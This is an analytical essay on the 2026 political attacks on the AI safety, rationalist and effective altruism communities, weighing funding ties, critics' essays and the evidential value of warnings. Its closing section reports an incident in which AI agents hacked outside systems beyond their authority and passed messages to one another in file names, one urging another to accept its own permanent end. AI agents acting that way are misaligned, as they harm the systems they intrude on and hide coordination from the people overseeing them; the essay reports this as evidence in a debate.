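The network did help Coxon, but the rest of the theory doesn't fit the profile well. A friend had urged him to move out of pretraining because it might be dangerous, but he stayed. A former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher" with ordinary worries, and friends hadn't expected him to resign on ethical grounds. He also left two months before his shares vested. People about to make an unpopular announcement usually ask sympathetic people for help, so the network's help is weak evidence of why he resigned.

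Coxon's most quoted claim, about what his colleagues believed, is well supported, regardless of who helped to publicise it. His colleagues could have denied it, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed it within hours and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than one in ten. The software engineer Ian Duncan recounts this in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), a long critical essay about the rationalists. Jasmine Sun had heard much the same from lab researchers in private.

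### The administration names an enemy

The argument that rich donors had manufactured the fear of AI was about a year old. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's distrust. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups that wanted strict AI regulation. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried.

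After Coxon's post, right-wing accounts on X again traced funding. *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, by DataRepublican, describes starting with nonprofits such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and repeatedly finding effective altruists. Within a week the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) also described the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

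The New York Post's stories gave the campaign particular people to focus on. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) describes two of the Post's stories. One linked Dario Amodei and other advocates of a slowdown to a "group of woke elitists". The other was about the relationship between Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Aella, the sex writer who helped run the video boot camp at Lighthaven, and it barely discussed his arguments. Fred Turner, a Stanford historian of technology culture, told the magazine that mixing policy with questions of sexual style confuses the issue. That is a fair criticism of the Soares story, but Mother Jones is hostile to the administration and picked stories that were easy to criticise. The Post also reported on METR's personal ties to Amodei, which is a more serious subject.

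In *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026), Maria Curi and Marc Caputo of Axios then reported on a memo by a Trump political adviser outside the White House. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and prefers "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and named Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. The adviser also listed views on abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds that were likely to upset conservatives, without directly attributing any of them to Amodei. The New York Times had linked Scott Alexander to Charles Murray's views on race in much the same way in 2021.

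Amodei did not found effective altruism, but he is close to one of its early leaders. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, was once Amodei's roommate and is now married to his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, a news-agency explainer. Bankman-Fried was also an early investor in Anthropic. The connections the adviser
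 drew on are therefore real, although Daniela Amodei has said of effective altruism, "I don't identify with that terminology".

Even before the memo, the culture had become a reason to keep people out. Months earlier, some Anthropic staff had asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that the White House had advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

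Congress was more welcoming. Matt Stieb reported in New York Magazine's Intelligencer that Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. By September, when he had a meeting planned with one representative, others stopped by to ask questions such as how much time was left (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*). Soares counted about six in all. This is his own account of his success, though other members of Congress had publicly called for action. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that critics saw the administration's attacks as a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

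### Critics on the left, and after the election

Trump's advisers and some of their opponents agreed on little, but both were hostile to the movement. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argued that the philosophy, especially its longtermist version, gives billionaires a moral excuse for getting richer. NPR's guide to the debate, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), described a range of competing factions, though others saw only two sides.

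The midterm elections in November encouraged the left-wing critics. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Émile Torres (2026) announced plans for an institute to oppose the ideologies Torres groups under that acronym, which include rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres hoped that young progressives entering Congress would listen. If they do, effective altruists may face hostile lawmakers in both parties.

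Critics had used the word "cult" for group houses, and it was now also applied to a publicly traded company. On 25 November the British magazine The New World published d'Ancona (2026), *Inside the cult of Anthropic*. Its summary contrasts the company's "pious claims" about preventing an apocalypse with its share sale and the speed of the technology. This is a charge of hypocrisy, which readers can judge by what Anthropic does. Five days later Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model. A sceptic could fairly call the delay a small sacrifice for the company, but it has little to do with whether Anthropic is a cult.

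### The case for scrutiny

In September Anthropic asked METR to spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which its models had hacked outside systems. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), citing the Post, pointed out that METR had grown out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, Amodei's former housemate and colleague. It is reasonable for the public to know this, because a company that chooses a safety inspector from among its chief executive's old friends should explain the choice, even if the inspector is honest. The Blaze also counted it against METR that several of its staff came from Oxford, though that shows very little.

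The money also reaches government. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, some of whom went on to work on AI in federal departments and congressional committees. Even if the advice a funder pays for is good, officials may also want advice from people it doesn't pay.

Some critics also object to the authority that AI safety advocates claim. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) reported that Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared them to Marxist-Leninists. He argued that both groups claim special knowledge of where history is going and conclude that an enlightened few must restrict everyone else. Palantir sells AI, so Sankar has a commercial interest in the matter. Holly Elmore, who has no such interest, made a related complaint. In Liron Shapira's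 interview *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, she said Yudkowsky had wanted a small team at MIRI to build an AI and use it to change the world without asking anyone's consent. Shapira thought Yudkowsky's plans had allowed for consent. The complaint is weaker against MIRI's present campaign for an international halt, since governments would have to agree to it.

People who want this kind of power over a technology should expect questions about their funding, their friendships and how they treat one another. The misconduct investigations of 2023 are relevant because an organisation that handles complaints badly may also handle other warnings badly.

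### Duncan and Gyges

Duncan argues in a long essay that to judge how serious the warning is, the public must understand the people giving it. He describes a social scene in which friendships, funding and sexual relationships connect people across the organisations that now ask for the public's trust, though he doesn't allege a secret society.

Much of his evidence comes from other people's reporting. He cites an Interfaith America article for his description of a solstice ceremony in December 2025, where nearly 500 people sat in a Berkeley music hall while the chandeliers went out one by one and an organiser told them he didn't think humanity would make it. He links to an Axios interview for his account of Coxon giving up his shares, and to Mowshowitz, one of the community's own writers, for his count of worried members of Congress. A synthesis like this can be valuable, since few readers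 will follow 15 years of articles, but it adds no new witnesses and so doesn't further confirm the original reports.

Duncan writes that many sources document all of his summary, but the sources don't support all his adjectives. He calls the Lighthaven boot camp a "propaganda residency", which is debatable. Residents could post about anything, but none seems to have disputed the danger of AI.

Some claims also changed when they were republished in Chinese. The business site Huxiu published a translation within two days, titled *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026). Coxon had written that his colleagues feared extinction by the end of the decade, but the translation has "century". Duncan had said that members of a splinter group "have been linked to six deaths". Huxiu wrote in its summary that the group had caused at least six homicides, though two of the dead were the group's own members.

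Huxiu's summary also lists Duncan's remedies: compulsory disclosure of interests, independent replication and outside oversight. These are the best part of his case, because they would be useful whether or not the warnings are right, and none requires deciding whether rationalists are too strange to trust.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* that Yudkowsky's circle is the centre of AI safety and that everyone else in the field is in effect a smokescreen for it. The evidence for Yudkowsky's influence is strong and comes from public documents. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Gyges also cites two conference schedules that put Yudkowsky and Elon Musk at the same events in 2015. These are much weaker evidence than Altman's posts, because attending the same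 events doesn't show that Yudkowsky influenced Musk.

Gyges also cites Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME essay as an example of support for risking nuclear war to stop AI research anywhere on Earth. Yudkowsky did accept some risk of a nuclear exchange, but the quoted passage is about preventing large training runs, which are a small part of AI research.

The opening bases the title's claim on a post by Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who complained on X that Yudkowsky and Soares were "so deep in their sex cult". The post is an insult, not an investigative finding, and Roon went on to call Yudkowsky one of the century's most powerful philosophers. The wider community also poorly fits a useful definition of a cult. The smokescreen claim would have to apply to people such as Geoffrey Hinton, who spent decades building neural networks before he began warning about them.

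### Two replies

Noah Smith responded to the memo on Noahpinion, arguing that the White House had the wrong group. He wrote that the "AI safety obsessives" it was attacking were rationalists, and that effective altruism probably had much less influence on the debate than people thought. He is right about where the ideas started. Concern for shrimp, for example, comes from effective altruists' work on animal welfare and has no bearing on whether anyone can control an AI.

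But Smith's correction wouldn't help Anthropic much. The Standard describes the two movements as sharing many members and ideas, and effective altruist donors paid for much of the research. In a memo with the labels corrected, rationalists would get the blame for the theory and effective altruists for the money, and Amodei would still have personal ties to the effective altruists.

In his weekly newsletter in October, Mowshowitz objected that the main strategy against the growing alarm was to personally attack anyone associated with AI safety, in the hope that people would pick the opposite side out of dislike. The Post's story about Soares fits that description, but the questions about METR do not, because they concern the reliability of a particular investigator. Mowshowitz groups the two together, which makes it too easy for his side to dismiss a legitimate question along with the gossip.

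People who warn about AI can also get personal. That autumn Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had signed a 2020 petition to keep Alexander's full name private, to a debate about AI. Pinker declined, denied making personal attacks and set out four arguments against the claim that AI is dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander promised to answer the arguments first and then impugn Pinker's honour. Readers can assess their exchange about intelligence without knowing how either man lives. Pinker objected that intelligence isn't a single quantity, and Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that his case only requires this trend to continue.

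Elmore thought the community's image did damage, even if logically it shouldn't matter. She told Shapira that Yudkowsky had made her public work harder by posing for a photograph with Aella. Shapira thought she was asking too much of Yudkowsky, who had laid the movement's foundations. Elmore is surely right that voters judge a cause partly by its spokesmen.

### Does it matter where a belief came from?

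Rejecting a claim because of how someone came to believe it is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A woman might believe a bridge is unsafe because her father, who hated the company that built it, told her so. Her reason is poor, but the bridge may still be cracked. Even Talking Points Memo's harshly critical *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* accepted this. It called the rationalists' ideas a mix of the absurd and the nonsensical, but added that it doesn't follow that AI is fine.

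Her upbringing does affect how much her warning should worry anyone else. The useful question is how much likelier she would be to give it if the bridge were unsafe than if it were sound. In terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the claim is true ÷ chance of the warning if it is false)

Suppose a reader thinks a claim about AI has a 10 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. A researcher who has believed the claim since school might warn about it 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 75 per cent of the time if it were false. The ratio is 1.2, so the researcher's warning should raise the reader's estimate only to about 12 per cent. An engineer with no such background and a lot of money to lose might speak up 40 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 5 per cent if it were false. That ratio is 8, so the engineer's warning should raise the estimate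 from 10 to 47 per cent.

A predictable warning is still weak evidence of danger. It would be evidence against the danger only if rationalists were more likely to give the warning when the danger wasn't real, and nobody has shown that. The computer scientist Cal Newport came close to the right version of the criticism in a New York Times column that Singal discusses. Newport argued that apocalyptic talk from AI leaders doesn't mean they have seen special evidence, because rationalists always talk that way. This is a good reason to give their warnings less weight, but not to feel reassured.

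The number of witnesses can also mislead. Ten independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would multiply the odds by about six. If the ten witnesses are friends who would all speak or all stay silent, their warnings count as one. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* observed that people from these circles are everywhere among both those building AI and those raising the alarm, so agreement between a lab and a nonprofit may be less independent than it looks.

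The same skepticism applies to people who say there is nothing to fear. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, calls predictions of armageddon irresponsible, but he sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. Singal makes this point about Huang, and discloses that he himself donates to effective altruist causes and knows some of the people involved. Those ties are a reason to check his point, but it holds up.

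### One claim without the rationalists

For years, people at MIRI warned about something like a leading AI company losing control of its own agents and failing to notice. Even a reader who completely distrusts them can judge whether this is possible by looking at July's incident.

Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, detected it without relying on any theory about superintelligence and told OpenAI. OpenAI had a strong incentive to deny that its own agents were responsible, but it allowed an investigation. The Federal Trade Commission began examining OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking and loss of control, even though the government it belongs to was calling the danger a hoax. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. An open investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, but these officials can demand records that a nonprofit can only request.

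The Senate hearing on rogue AI is weaker evidence. According to the account Mowshowitz published, senators from both parties seemed to take the problem seriously. But at least three of the five witnesses came from AI safety organisations, so the senators' concern may reflect how persuasive those witnesses were.

METR's ties to rationalists and effective altruists matter for the details that readers know only from its report. The report described agents leaving messages for one another in file names, including one that asked another agent to accept its own permanent end. OpenAI had limited what METR could examine. Readers don't depend on METR for the basic facts, so the claim about losing control stands without testimony from any rationalist or effective altruist.

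The incident is not enough evidence for the fear that future agents will kill everyone. That fear also depends on how fast AI improves, whether methods of control keep up, and what a more capable system would do if it escaped. No one has yet observed those things, so readers have to rely more on argument and expert judgement, and the experts' backgrounds matter more. Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers, with its median estimate of 5 per cent, is a better check than the opinions of Coxon's friends, because respondents were chosen for publishing at major conferences rather than for their connections in Berkeley. Grace belongs to the community, but a critic who suspects her questions are biased could rerun the survey with different ones.
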